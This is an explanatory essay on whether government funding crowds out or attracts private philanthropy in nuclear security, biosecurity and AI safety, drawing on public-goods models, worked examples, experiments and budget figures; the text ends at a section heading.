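# Does government funding drive out or attract philanthropy in nuclear security, biosecurity and AI safety?

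## What crowding out means, and who pays for work on catastrophic risks

In the economics of charity, crowding out is a fall in private giving that happens because a government funds the same cause or organisation. Crowding in is a rise in private giving caused by government funding. Economists have mostly looked for these effects among ordinary charities, such as social services and arts organisations, but they could also occur in three fields that deal with catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill millions of people or more. Nuclear security is work to prevent the use and spread of nuclear weapons. Biosecurity is work to prevent and contain pandemics, whether natural or engineered. AI safety is work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Governments now pay for work in all three fields, including some that only foundations used to fund, and foundations have to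 decide how to respond.

One reason to expect crowding out is that a lower risk of nuclear war is a public good, which benefits everyone, including people who didn't pay for it. A donor who cares only about how low the risk gets has no reason to mind who pays to lower it. If the state raises taxes and spends the money on the problem, that donor can cut their donation by the same amount and get the same result. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, a survey from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), presents this argument as the basic hypothesis and then gives reasons why real donors depart from it. For example, many enjoy giving for its own sake, and paying taxes doesn't give them that enjoyment.

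### A small numerical case

Suppose donors give 200 a year to a field and the state gives nothing. The state then adds 100. The table shows four ways donors might respond.

| Donors' response | Private giving afterwards | Total for the field | Crowd-out rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw nothing | 200 | 300 | 0% |
| Withdraw 60 | 140 | 240 | 60% |
| Withdraw 100 | 100 | 200 | 100% |
| Add 20 | 220 | 320 | −20% (crowding in) |

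The crowd-out rate is the fall in private giving caused by each extra dollar of government money. If ΔG is the change in government funding and ΔP is the change in private giving that it causes, the rate is c = −ΔP/ΔG, and the field's total funding changes by (1 − c) × ΔG. At a rate of 60%, each extra public dollar adds 40 cents to the total. Public money achieves nothing only if the rate is 100% and the state buys the same things that the donors used to buy.

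Private giving can fall while public funding rises without any crowding out, because that definition requires the public funding to cause the fall. Persbo and Seyle (2025), in *Reclaiming Relevance*, describe how the W. Alton Jones and Ford foundations left nuclear work in the 2000s, after which many organisations turned to governments for money. On a chart this would look like crowding out, even though the private funders left before the organisations sought public money.

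### What donors do and what a donor should do

How donors respond to government funding is a factual question, separate from the practical question of how they should respond. The practical answer depends on marginal value, which is the good that the next dollar would do. This can differ greatly from the average good done by each dollar already spent, because a field may have done enormous good with its early funding and have little left that is worth funding.

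How donors respond to government funding doesn't show how they should respond. If they reliably withdraw 100 whenever the state adds 100, they might be abandoning work that the state has not taken over, out of a vague sense that somebody is now dealing with the problem. If they never change their giving, they may have checked and found that their money still does as much good as before, or their boards may only review the programme once a decade. Likewise, even an excellent argument that donors should leave a field is not evidence that they do.

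Heavy crowding out among other donors is, if anything, a reason for a donor to stay in a field. Suppose the field has 200 in funding and the state adds 100. If the other donors withdraw 100 between them, the field still has 200. Provided the state buys roughly what those donors bought, the next dollar does about as much good as before, and the remaining donor has no new reason to leave. If the other donors all stay, the field has 300, somebody has probably paid for the best projects already, and the case for moving elsewhere is stronger.

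### One organisation, one field, one budget

A crowd-out rate also depends on which recipients it covers. Suppose the state gives 100 to a think tank that works on arms control, and the think tank's donors cut their gifts to it by 60. They give 40 of that to other nuclear groups and 15 to biosecurity, and keep the remaining 5. The crowd-out rate is 60% for the think tank, but 20% for nuclear security as a whole, because 40 of the 60 stayed in the field. Across all the donors' giving, it is 5%.

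All three numbers are correct, but an argument that confuses one with another will be mistaken. Most of the statistical evidence concerns single organisations, because researchers compare the government grants a charity receives with the donations it receives. The economist Abigail Payne's early estimate, which NBER reports, is of this kind. A rate measured this way will usually overstate crowding out across the field, since some of the lost gifts go to other organisations in it. But the field-wide rate could also be higher, because donors who see the state fund one nuclear group might decide that the whole subject is taken care of and cut their gifts to the others too.

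For a foundation, the boundary around the whole budget is probably the least interesting of the three, because the foundation will mostly give its money away somewhere. Founders Pledge, an organisation whose members promise part of their wealth to charity, supports both a diplomatic dialogue between the United States, Russia and China and work on the overlap of AI and biosecurity. If a funder like that moves a million dollars from nuclear work to biosecurity, nuclear security loses a million dollars but total philanthropy stays the same. Whether the world is better off depends on what the money would have bought in each field.

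### Who pays for nuclear security

One account in the US federal budget is a convenient measure of public money for reducing nuclear risk. Congress provided $2.367 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a budget request to Congress, and the department asked for $2.390 billion for 2027. (An overview table in the department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* gives $2.416 billion for 2026, which is 2% more.) The department uses the money to remove weapons-usable uranium and plutonium from sites abroad, help catch nuclear smugglers, develop sensors that detect nuclear explosions and keep an emergency team ready. The total would barely change in 2027, but the request cuts nonproliferation programmes by 10%, to $1.69 billion, and raises counterterrorism and incident response by 29%, to $686 million.

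The account excludes what the State Department, the Department of War and other countries spend on the same problem. It also excludes spending on the weapons themselves, and including that spending causes a lot of confusion. For 2027, the agency that runs the account requested $27.44 billion for the warhead stockpile, more than eleven times as much as for the account, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons' *2025 Nuclear Weapons Spending Reaches $119 billion* puts spending on the arsenals of all nine nuclear-armed states at $119 billion in 2025, including over $69 billion by the United States.

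Comparisons between donors and governments often use totals of this second kind. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, compares private giving with $63.4 billion a year of US government spending to show how small the private sum is. That is a fair comparison of relative power. But government spending on submarines can't take over a foundation's work, because no foundation would have bought them. This holds even if, as some would argue, weapons spending belongs in the total because deterrence lowers the risk of war. For questions about crowding out, $2.4 billion is a much better figure than $63.4 billion, though even the smaller figure includes a great deal that no donor would fund.

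Private giving is about a fiftieth of the smaller figure. Toma puts it at roughly $47 million a year between 2014 and 2020. About $15 million of that came from the MacArthur Foundation, which has since left the field. Her data come from the Peace and Security Funders Group, a network of foundations that compiles them with Candid, which collects information about grants. Their *Peace and Security Funding Index* covers private foundations, public charities and community foundations, so it would miss a rich individual's gift made directly to a university.

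The yearly totals vary widely around the average. Manifold's *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site, lists them from the same database: $45.9 million in 2016, $72.9 million in 2017, $83.7 million in 2018, $49.8 million in 2019, $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. Some of this variation is probably due to bookkeeping, if the database counts a large multi-year grant in the year it was awarded. The totals for the latest years are also the least reliable because grant records often arrive late, so the fall to $27.2 million may be real, partly real or mostly the result of missing records.

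Newer announcements are at least consistent with a field that receives tens of millions of dollars. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2026) lists twenty grants from the largest private donor in the field. On the same day, a group of funders organised by Carnegie gave $5.44 million to twelve projects (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*, 2026). Eight of Carnegie's grants, worth about $3 million, are its share of those twelve projects, so without double counting the two announcements total about $10.7 million. Nearly 500 applicants competed for the twelve awards, so there may be plenty of unfunded work, though the count doesn't show how good the other applications were.

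Donors pay for quite different work from the government. *Nuclear Weapons Policy*, an older review by the large US funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), found that foundations mostly paid for policy research and graduate education. They also paid for some advocacy and for "track II" diplomacy, in which analysts meet current and former officials outside formal negotiations. Carnegie's 2026 grants fund much the same mix, plus war games and training for journalists.

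### Who pays for biosecurity

Total spending on biosecurity is harder to calculate because much ordinary public health and medical research also bears on pandemics. One recent figure for public funding is the $6.7 billion that four US health agencies received in fiscal year 2025 for vaccines, drugs, tests and other medical supplies for emergencies. The figure comes from the *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), published by ASPR, the federal agency that prepares for such emergencies. About $2.9 billion went to research at the National Institutes of Health, $2.1 billion to the office that takes promising products through to approval, and $1 billion to the national stockpile.

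The figure is an imperfect measure of biosecurity spending, because it includes antidotes for chemical attacks and treatments for radiation but excludes the Department of War's programmes and any emergency money that Congress approves during an outbreak. Even with billions in government funding, the agencies involved report a large unmet need. ASPR estimates that they need $66.9 billion over five years and would fall $33.5 billion short if budgets stayed at the level proposed for 2026. That estimate may be too high, since agencies seldom underestimate their own needs and this one deliberately ignores competing priorities. Still, it is not clear that funding will grow soon. ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* asks for $3.3 billion for ASPR alone, $355 million less than the year before.

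Much public money for biosecurity also serves other purposes. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity*, an early look at the field, cites a count that put US civilian biosecurity spending in 2012 at $5.6 billion, of which $478 million, less than a tenth, went to programmes with no other purpose. The proportion may well have changed since then, but biosecurity work still has other uses. For example, a laboratory that studies influenza is useful against seasonal flu as well as in a pandemic.

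The private total depends even more on definitions. Foundations worldwide gave perhaps $1 billion a year in the early 2020s, if biosecurity includes vaccine development, disease surveillance, drug-resistant infections and basic research on how pathogens cause disease. That estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or three. More than half of the total comes from the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation. The total also includes CEPI, an international vaccine coalition that gets much of its own money from governments, so not all of the $1 billion is private. If biosecurity means only work aimed at the very worst pandemics, including engineered ones, the private total is something like $40 million.

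The $6.7 billion in American public spending is about seven times private funding on the broad definition and more than 150 times on the narrow one. Both ratios are imperfect comparisons, because the private figures are worldwide. A donor who hears that governments spend billions on biosecurity should ask what counts as biosecurity, because the definition changes the ratio by a factor of 25.

### AI safety, and three views of what to do

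AI safety is the newest of the three fields. Outside the AI companies, donors paid for most AI safety work until governments began to set up institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, that test advanced AI systems or fund safety research. Donors still support independent research groups, training programmes and policy work. The fields have also begun to overlap. The Department of Energy plans to use part of its nonproliferation money to keep nuclear experts who can evaluate how much frontier AI models could reveal about nuclear and radiological weapons.

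There are three main positions on how a donor should respond to public money in fields like these. The first is that donors should leave once governments fund a field, because public money pays for the best opportunities and the next private dollar does more good on a problem that governments ignore. The second is that government money attracts donors, and should, because a public grant signals quality and makes the recipient less risky to fund. The third is that governments and donors mostly buy different things, so a donor should stay and shift towards work that the state cannot or will not pay for.

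## The case for leaving when governments fund a field

The economic case for leaving begins with a model in which donors give one dollar less for every dollar the government spends. The model describes real donors poorly, but a foundation that cares only about results can still use it as advice, and this is the strongest form of the argument for leaving.

### The pure public-goods model

Suppose donors care only about their own consumption and how much money a good cause receives from all sources. Warr (1982), in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, analysed charity to the poor in roughly this way. He found that when a government transfers a little more to the poor, donors cut their gifts by exactly the same amount, so the transfers only start to help once gifts have fallen to zero. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, then built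 the general model that economists still use. Each person chooses a gift while taking everyone else's gifts as fixed, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody wants to change their own gift. Under weak assumptions there is only one such equilibrium.

In a simple example, two donors each have an income of 90 and the utility function U = 0.8 ln(c) + 0.2 ln(G), where c is the donor's own consumption and G is the field's total funding. The logarithms mean that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The next dollar adds 0.8/c if the donor spends it on consumption and 0.2/G if it goes to the field, so a donor stops giving when these are equal, which happens when c = 4G. If each donor gives 10, each consumes 80 and the field has 20. Since 80 is four times 20, neither wants to give more or less.

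Now the state taxes each donor 4 and spends the total of 8 on the field. If each donor still gave 10, the field would have 28 and each donor would have only 76 left to consume, far less than four times 28. So each donor cuts their gift by 4, the amount of the tax, to 6. The field then has 12 in gifts and 8 in public money, which makes 20 again, and each donor again consumes 80.

The result changes if the state taxes someone who doesn't give. A third person with the same preferences and an income of 50 would give nothing, because with G at 20 only people with incomes above 80 want to give. If the state taxes her 9 and spends it on the field, the two donors again cut their gifts to 6 each. Their total gifts fall from 20 to 12 and G rises only to 21, so the crowd-out rate is 89%. Each donor has 4 more to consume, so nearly all of her tax has in effect gone to them.

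| Case | Public money | Each donor's gift | Each donor's consumption | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public funding | 0 | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| Tax of 4 on each donor | 8 | 6 | 80 | 20 |
| Tax of 9 on a non-donor | 9 | 6 | 84 | 21 |
| Tax of 18 on each donor | 36 | 0 | 72 | 36 |

The last row shows the tax that would make the two donors as well off as possible. On their own they give too little, because each ignores the benefit of their gift to the other. At a tax of 18 they give nothing, but the field has 36 instead of 20 and both donors are better off. This supports the case for leaving, because in this example the government has taken over the field and funds it better than the donors did.

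Complete crowding out has limits. *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods* (Andreoni and Bergstrom, 1996) explains that donors can fully offset a tax by giving less only if the tax is no larger than the gift they would otherwise have made. The paper also shows that a government can raise the total by subsidising gifts. In the example, if the state refunded half of every gift and covered the cost with an equal tax on both donors, G would rise to about 25.7. The prediction of complete crowding out therefore applies to direct government spending, not to every way of using public money.

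Neutrality also requires that the people who pay the tax are donors, as Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) emphasise in their review of the result, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*. Taxpayers in general pay for government programmes, so the realistic case for a foundation is a tax on a non-donor. But the crowd-out rate can still be high in that case. With n identical donors like the two above, it is 4n/(4n + 1), which is 80% for one donor and 98% for ten.

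### Why donors give anyway

If public spending grows large enough, the donors in the model stop giving. In the example, this happens when public money reaches 20 if the donors pay the tax, or 22.5 if other people do. Roberts (1984) argued that something similar happened to American charity for the poor. In his model, politics produces larger transfers than altruistic taxpayers want, and private charity falls to zero. He dated the change to the 1930s, when the federal government began to intervene on a large scale. When he wrote, private charity came to more than $50 billion, but very little went to the poor. The timing alone is weak evidence because the Depression also cut donors' incomes, but it is harder to explain by the Depression why so little charity went to the poor fifty years later.

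Nuclear security doesn't fit this pattern. The Department of Energy's nonproliferation account is about fifty times as large as private giving, far beyond the point at which the donors in the model would have stopped giving. Yet private funders are still looking for projects, as Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) shows.

Economists noticed early that the model was too extreme. Bernheim (1986), in *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods*, concluded that its central assumption, that people care about their own gifts only because they add to the total, has untenable implications. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that in the model, the fraction of people who give shrinks towards zero as the population grows. Even if everyone has the same income, the total barely responds to the number of donors.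 With a hundred donors in the example above instead of two, each would give about 0.22 and the field would have 22.4, hardly more than before. These predictions are hard to reconcile with a charity like the Red Cross, which raises large sums from many donors.

Andreoni corrected the model in 1989 and 1990 by adding the enjoyment of giving, which he called warm glow. *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (Andreoni, 1990) concluded that crowding out would then be incomplete.

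The two donors also illustrate this if each has the utility function 52 ln(c) + 7 ln(G) + 3 ln(g), where g is the donor's own gift. (The original function is equivalent to weights of 52, 13 and 0.) Without the state, they still give 10 each. When the state taxes each of them 4 and spends the 8 on the field, each cuts their gift only from 10 to 8, so G rises to 24 and the crowd-out rate is 50%. Each donor also keeps giving at least 4.9 however much other taxpayers contribute, because only a donor's own gift produces the warm glow.

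Some experimental evidence supports partial crowding out. In Andreoni's *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (1993), students played a laboratory game designed to favour complete crowding out, but they offset only about 72% of a tax by giving less.

Even with warm glow, the crowd-out rate can end up close to zero or 100%. Ribar and Wilhelm (2002), in *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior*, studied what happens in the model as the number of donors grows. Each additional donor offsets part of the increase the others have left in place, which pushes the rate towards 100%. But more donors also means the cause is better funded, so each of them cares less about the total and gives mostly for the glow, which pushes the rate towards zero. In very large groups one of these effects nearly always dominates, and for the utility functions economists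 usually choose, the rate goes to zero. Nuclear security has only a handful of large private funders, so the result for very large groups may have little bearing on it.

Warm glow may explain why donors stay in a field, but it doesn't give a foundation a good reason to stay. Programme staff may be proud of what they have built, and trustees may enjoy being associated with it, but these benefits to the foundation don't make nuclear war less likely. A foundation that wants only to reduce the risk should act like the donors in the pure model, who get no warm glow.

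A more respectable reason for private giving to persist is that public and private money may buy different things, which would make the case for leaving much weaker. *Bergstrom, Blume and Varian*'s model assumes that the two buy the same thing. *A taxonomy of public provision* makes the related argument that where government and private provision exist side by side, the good is probably not a public good at all.

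### Foundations move money rather than keep it

Donors in the model spend the money they withdraw on themselves, but a foundation usually moves it to another cause, so its leaving can be a gain overall.

Suppose a foundation has $100 to divide between nuclear security and biosecurity, and values the two fields equally. Total value is ln(N) + ln(B), where N and B are each field's funding from all sources. If nobody else gives, the foundation puts $50 into each. If the government then adds $40 to nuclear security and the foundation changes nothing, nuclear security has $90 and biosecurity has $50, so the next dollar does 1.8 times as much good in biosecurity. The foundation does best if it moves $20 from nuclear security to biosecurity, which leaves both fields with $70.

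The crowd-out rate for nuclear security is 50%, but the foundation moved its money to biosecurity, so that field also benefits from the government's programme. If the government put 100 or more into nuclear security, the foundation would do best to leave completely.

This conclusion depends on what other donors do. Suppose two foundations with 50 each divide their money equally between nuclear security and biosecurity. The state then adds 40 to nuclear security, and both foundations respond by moving 20 to biosecurity. Nuclear security now has 50 and biosecurity has 90, which is as unbalanced as if neither foundation had moved. If only one had moved 20, each field would have 70. A donor who wants to leave should therefore find out who else is leaving.

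Staying can also achieve less than it seems to if the government spends less on a cause when private gifts rise. *Crowding Out of Private Donations and Government Grants* (Heutel, 2007) models this response. If everyone is identical and pays the same tax, a welfare-maximising government cuts its spending by a dollar for every extra dollar of gifts. A foundation that stayed in such a field would mostly be saving the treasury money. This seems unlikely to matter for a budget of $2.4 billion, since Congress probably won't notice a $2 million grant to a think tank. It is more plausible for a small programme that the foundation and the state fund together.

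Leaving also frees staff time. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (Todd, 2024) reports on conversations with senior people who work on catastrophic risks. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) A reader asked why Coefficient Giving didn't do more for nuclear security, when it could have doubled the field's private funding at little cost to itself. Todd's guess was that AI safety and the worst pandemics were more pressing, and he added that small grants in an unfamiliar field take staff time that could go to larger grants elsewhere. This is a reason for a very large foundation to leave or stay away, but it applies much less to a medium-sized donor who specialises. Todd thought nuclear security might suit such a donor.

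### Neglectedness and the $4 billion

Donors more often argue for leaving on the grounds that the field is no longer neglected. The best projects in a field tend to get money first, so later money goes to worse ones. If the good a field does is proportional to the logarithm of its total funding, each doubling of funding does the same amount of good, and the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total. The next dollar would then do as much good in a field with $4 billion as in one with $100 million only if the better-funded field were forty times as promising in other respects.

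Vasco Grilo applied this kind of reasoning to nuclear security in a comment under Todd's post on 6 May 2024. Todd had estimated philanthropic funding for the field at perhaps $30 million a year, and had cited this as an example of how the next grant might now do more good than in the past. Grilo objected that philanthropic money is a small part of what the world spends on the problem. He used the same figure as Toma, about $47 million a year, which is 1.16% of an estimated total of $4.04 billion. On the logarithmic assumption, if every philanthropist left, the next dollar would become only about 1.2% more valuable.

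How much a funder's withdrawal raises the value of the next dollar depends heavily on which funding is counted. Founders Pledge estimates that the MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal reduced philanthropic funding to about $30 million a year. The fall from $47 million makes the next dollar 57% more valuable if only philanthropy counts, but only about 0.4% more valuable if all $4.04 billion counts.

Grilo's total is uncertain because it is based on a guess by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that the world spends between $1 billion and $10 billion a year on preventing nuclear war. He treated those figures as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long upper tail, and took its mean. But the uncertainty doesn't matter much for his argument, because philanthropy's share would be small whether the total is $1 billion (4.7%) or $10 billion (0.5%).

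80,000 Hours had already adjusted this estimate for quality. It thought the true total was probably $10 billion or more, but reduced the figure because much of the money protects a single country or has little to do with the most destructive kinds of war. Elsewhere in the discussion, Grilo argued against weighting spending by its effectiveness, because donors look at neglectedness in order to judge effectiveness. If he had followed that rule here, he would have used the larger total, and philanthropy would have looked even less important.

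The most important assumption is that a government dollar pays for the same work as a foundation dollar. Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge challenged this the same evening. He suspected that the estimate included reactor safety and probably some maintenance of the nuclear arsenal, much of which has little to do with preventing nuclear war. He compared this to adding up spending on AI ethics and on making AI more capable, and concluding that AI safety isn't neglected. He suggested adding up the budgets of the relevant government offices instead, such as the State Department's arms control bureau. That bureau had $31.2 million in fiscal year 2013, less than the $47 million from philanthropy. One bureau's old budget doesn't show what the whole government spends, but a proper count of the relevant offices could well come to much less than $4 billion.

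Grilo replied that most of the spending Ruhl had listed is relevant. War becomes more likely as more countries get nuclear weapons, for example, and they can't build the weapons without uranium or plutonium. He is right that this work reduces the risk, but the neglectedness argument also requires government spending to make the foundation's next grant less valuable. Better locks on a uranium store barely reduce the value of talks between American and Chinese officials. Philanthropists give only $1 million to $4 million a year to unofficial diplomacy that involves the United States, according to Founders Pledge, so another $1 million would increase that by at least a quarter. And if only 1% of the $4 billion buys things that donors would otherwise pay for, losing all philanthropy would cut the relevant funding by more than half.

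Grilo preferred to compare specific projects instead of counting money. He cited Ruhl's estimate that doubling spending on nuclear security would save a life for about $1,550, which would make it roughly three times as cost-effective as the top charities of the evaluator GiveWell. He then estimated that campaigns for the welfare of farmed chickens were 446 times as cost-effective as the nuclear security spending. Many donors would reject that comparison because it depends on how much a chicken's suffering matters, but a donor who accepted it would have a reason to leave nuclear security even if governments spent nothing on it.

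## The case that government money attracts donors

Donors often know little about how good an organisation is, though most models of crowding out assume that they know this. If a government looks into an organisation before funding it, donors may treat the decision to fund it as evidence of its quality. Public money can also cover enough of an expensive project that donors find the rest worth paying for. Either effect could lead a donor who cares only about results to give more after the government contributes.

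### Grants as evidence of quality

Charities like to announce large gifts early in a campaign, although in the standard model of public goods this doesn't raise any more money. It can even raise less if the first donor can commit to giving only once, because she gives little and leaves the rest to others. Vesterlund (2002), in *The informational value of sequential fundraising*, suggested that charities announce gifts because most donors can't tell a good charity from a useless one. In her model, the first donor can pay to learn the charity's quality, and the second donor infers what she learned from the size of her announced gift. A good charity raises more money this way than if everyone had known its quality from the start.

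According to NBER's survey, a charity and its informed donors both have a reason to exaggerate its quality, so a sufficiently large gift convinces other donors more than praise does. Winning a government grant can also convince them.

Heutel (2009), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, put the government in the first donor's place. In this model the government learns how good a charity is, taxes everyone the same amount and gives the charity the money. Donors see the tax but not the quality. If better charities always get more, donors can work back from the tax to the quality before they choose their gifts. A slightly higher tax then changes each donor's gift by

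dg/dτ = [u″ + N·v_GG + v_Gα·α′(τ)] / [−u″ − v_GG]

where g is the gift, τ is the tax per person, N is the number of people and α is the charity's quality. The function u gives the donor's utility from consumption, and v gives the utility from the charity's total funding, G. Both u″ and v_GG are negative because each extra dollar adds less than the one before, so the first two terms on top reduce the gift. They represent ordinary crowding out. The last term represents the signal. It is large if the next dollar does much more good at a better charity (v_Gα) and if a higher tax greatly improves donors' opinion of the charity (α′). Gifts rise only if this term outweighs the other two. Heutel found no simple general condition for that, so the model shows that crowding in is possible but not that it is likely.

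A donor can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a government grant should change their confidence in an organisation. Suppose the state funds 60% of good organisations and 20% of poor ones, and a donor thinks an unfamiliar biosecurity group has a 20% chance of being good. Out of 100 such groups, 12 of the 20 good ones and 16 of the 80 poor ones would get grants. So 12 of the 28 groups with grants would be good, and a grant would raise the donor's confidence from 20% to about 43%. If the donor had started at 90%, a grant would raise it to about 96%.

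Donors learn most from a grant when they are unsure about a group. With these numbers, a grant raises a donor's confidence most, by 27 percentage points, when that confidence starts at about 37%. A donor who is nearly certain that a group does poor work learns little, since a grant raises a confidence of 2% only to about 6%. If the state funds 60% of both kinds of organisation, donors learn nothing from a grant. The same would be true of a programme that pays every eligible applicant by formula.

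### When the signal outweighs the money

Even if a government grant raises a donor's opinion of a group, the donor may give less because the group now needs less money. Both effects appear in a simple example that uses the preferences in Vesterlund's model. A donor divides 100 between consumption, c, and a gift to a group whose total funding is G. The donor's utility is √c + √G if the group is good and √c if it is useless. If the donor thinks the group is good with probability p, and the state gives it a grant of S that other people pay for, the donor's best gift is (100p² − S)/(1 + p²), or zero if that is negative.

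| Confidence before the grant | Gift with no grant | Gift after a grant of 10, if the state can't tell good from poor | Gift after a grant of 10, if the state funds 60% of good and 20% of poor groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.8 | 0 | 7.1 |
| 90% | 44.8 | 39.2 | 43.0 |

The informative grant nearly doubles the gift to the unfamiliar group, a crowd-out rate of −32%, and slightly reduces the gift to the familiar one, a rate of 18%. With a grant of 20, the donor's best gift would be zero even for the unfamiliar group. The donor's confidence would still rise to 43%, but the state would already have provided more than the donor wanted the group to have. So a government that wants to attract private money to little-known groups should choose them carefully and give them fairly small grants.

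### Projects that are worthless half-built

The other mechanism works even if everyone knows how good a project is. Suppose a high-security laboratory for dangerous pathogens costs $10 million and is useless unless it is fully funded. Donors would together give at most $6 million, so nobody gives anything. The effect of a state grant then depends on its size.

| State grant | Most that donors will give | Can the laboratory open? |
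|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | No |
| $2 million | $0 | No |
| $4 million | $6 million | Yes |
| $7 million | $3 million | Yes |
| $10 million | $0 | Yes |

The first $4 million in government money attracts $6 million in gifts, a crowd-out rate of −150%. After that, each additional $1 million in government money displaces $1 million in gifts. A researcher would find strong crowding in when comparing no grant with a $4 million grant, but complete crowding out when comparing a $4 million grant with a $10 million one, even though the donors and their preferences are the same.

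The $4 million makes the laboratory possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the other $6 million must come from three donors who would each give up to $2 million. Each would waste the money unless the other two also gave, so a donor who expects the others to hold back should hold back too. It is then a Nash equilibrium for nobody to give, even though all three would be better off if they all gave. Andreoni's 1998 theory of fundraising concerns this problem, which can arise even when donors are willing to cover the whole cost between them. A state grant of more than $8 million would solve it, because any one of the three would then pay the rest alone. But this certainty is expensive for the state, since the donors would contribute less than $2 million instead of $6 million.

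A promise to return every gift if the laboratory misses its target can reassure donors more cheaply than early money, because nobody then risks anything by giving first. Researchers can use refunds to test how early money works. It should make little difference to donors who can get a refund if it works only by reassuring them that a project will go ahead, but it should still increase their gifts if it works as evidence of quality.

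### An experiment with seed money

List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, ran this comparison for a new environmental policy centre at the University of Central Florida. They wrote to 3,000 local households with incomes above $70,000 that had given to charity before. They divided the households at random into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a $3,000 computer. They told households that the centre had already raised 10%, 33% or 67% of the price. At each level, they promised one group a refund if it missed its target, and told the other that the centre would spend the money on something else in that case.

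| Money already raised, per computer | Households that gave (of 1,000) | Gifts from the group without a refund | Gifts from the group with a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 (10%) | 37 | $202 | $379 |
| $1,000 (33%) | 64 | $805 | $863 |
| $2,000 (67%) | 82 | $1,485 | $1,775 |

Total gifts rose more than fivefold between the lowest and highest levels of seed money. More people gave, and the average gift rose from about $15 to about $40. Only the two groups with the most seed money reached their targets. For each computer, an extra dollar of seed money attracted roughly 80 cents in gifts, at both increases in the seed level. That is a large response, but a fundraiser who had to provide the seed money would lose money.

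Andreoni's theory correctly predicted that seed money would increase giving, but other results don't fit it. The theory implied that gifts would jump from nothing to at least the full amount once the seed money passed some threshold. Instead they rose steadily, and many people gave towards computers that the centre could not buy. Seed money also had a similar effect with and without refunds, which List and Lucking-Reiley considered the most serious problem for the theory. They found Vesterlund's explanation more promising, but noted that donors might also have treated the seed money as a hint about how much to give.

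The experiment is good evidence that early money can attract later money, because random assignment rules out a common cause. It is weaker evidence about government grants to groups that work on catastrophic risks. The letters asked households for small sums (the largest gift was $250), and donors had only a brochure and a letter to judge the centre by. A foundation's programme officer would have asked to see the centre's budget. The highest level of seed money was also only two-thirds of the cost, whereas public money often covers nearly all of a project. List and Lucking-Reiley expected gifts to fall as seed money approached 100%.

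### Evidence from charities' tax returns

Heutel tested the effect of actual government grants using the tax returns of 29,138 American social-service charities from 1998 to 2003. Simply comparing grants and gifts would be misleading, because a recession or a flood can increase both. Heutel therefore used an instrumental variable, something that changes government grants but should affect gifts in no other way. The instrument was the total each state's residents received from Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor elderly or disabled people that many states top up. A state government that is generous with benefits may also be generous with grants, and a charity's donors probably don't look at benefit payments when deciding how much to give. Heutel also controlled for local income, unemployment and politics, since generous voters might both elect generous governments and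 give more themselves.

Each extra dollar of grants brought in about 15 to 30 cents of gifts, so the crowd-out rate was between −15% and −30%. Heutel called this strong evidence, which seems too generous. The main estimate, 15 cents, narrowly missed statistical significance even at the loosest of the usual thresholds, and an estimate that used the previous year's grants was practically zero. The instruments also did badly on a standard test of strength, which is a serious problem because weak instruments bias an estimate towards the simple correlation they are supposed to correct.

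Two other results support Heutel's finding. The instruments were much stronger for the 1,701 charities dealing with crime and legal matters, and the estimate for them was higher, at 36 cents. A version that also accounted for each charity's past grants easily passed the strength test and gave 17 to 26 cents, though another test cast some doubt on whether the instruments were valid. Together, the results make a small positive effect more likely than a large negative one, at least for these charities and with this method. Other researchers have found quite different effects.

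The comparison by age is a better test of the signalling theory. Donors presumably know less about a new charity, so they should learn more from its first grants. In Heutel's main estimate by age, a dollar of grants attracts 96 cents in gifts, minus about 2.5 cents for each year since the charity gained tax-exempt status. That is 83 cents for a five-year-old charity and 45 cents for a twenty-year-old one, and beyond about 38 years grants begin to reduce gifts. The instruments are just as weak here, so the exact figures are not very reliable. But the estimated effect falls with age, as the theory predicts, and Heutel (2012), a later version under the same title, again found a stronger effect for younger charities. NBER's survey also reports that lottery grants in Britain attracted the most other income to small charities, which donors are less likely to know well.

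Besides signalling, fixed costs or matching grants could explain this pattern. A young charity is more likely to need an office, equipment and its first few staff, so a grant could attract gifts by covering those costs. Some of the grants may have been matching grants, which a government pays only if other people give. Hagen and Rattsø (2024), in *Strategic interaction in the market for charitable donations*, distinguish these from block grants, which come without that condition. Most research on crowding out is about block grants. Donors have a reason to give more when the state matches their gifts, even if they learn nothing about the charity. Heutel's data didn't record which grants were matched, and matching would explain the difference by age only if younger charities received a larger share of their public money as matching grants.

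The effect on a whole field may also be smaller than the effect on individual charities, since some of the extra gifts could have come from donors who would otherwise have supported a similar charity. A signal that only moves gifts between charities is useful if it moves them to better ones, but it doesn't increase the field's total funding.

### Who could still learn from a grant

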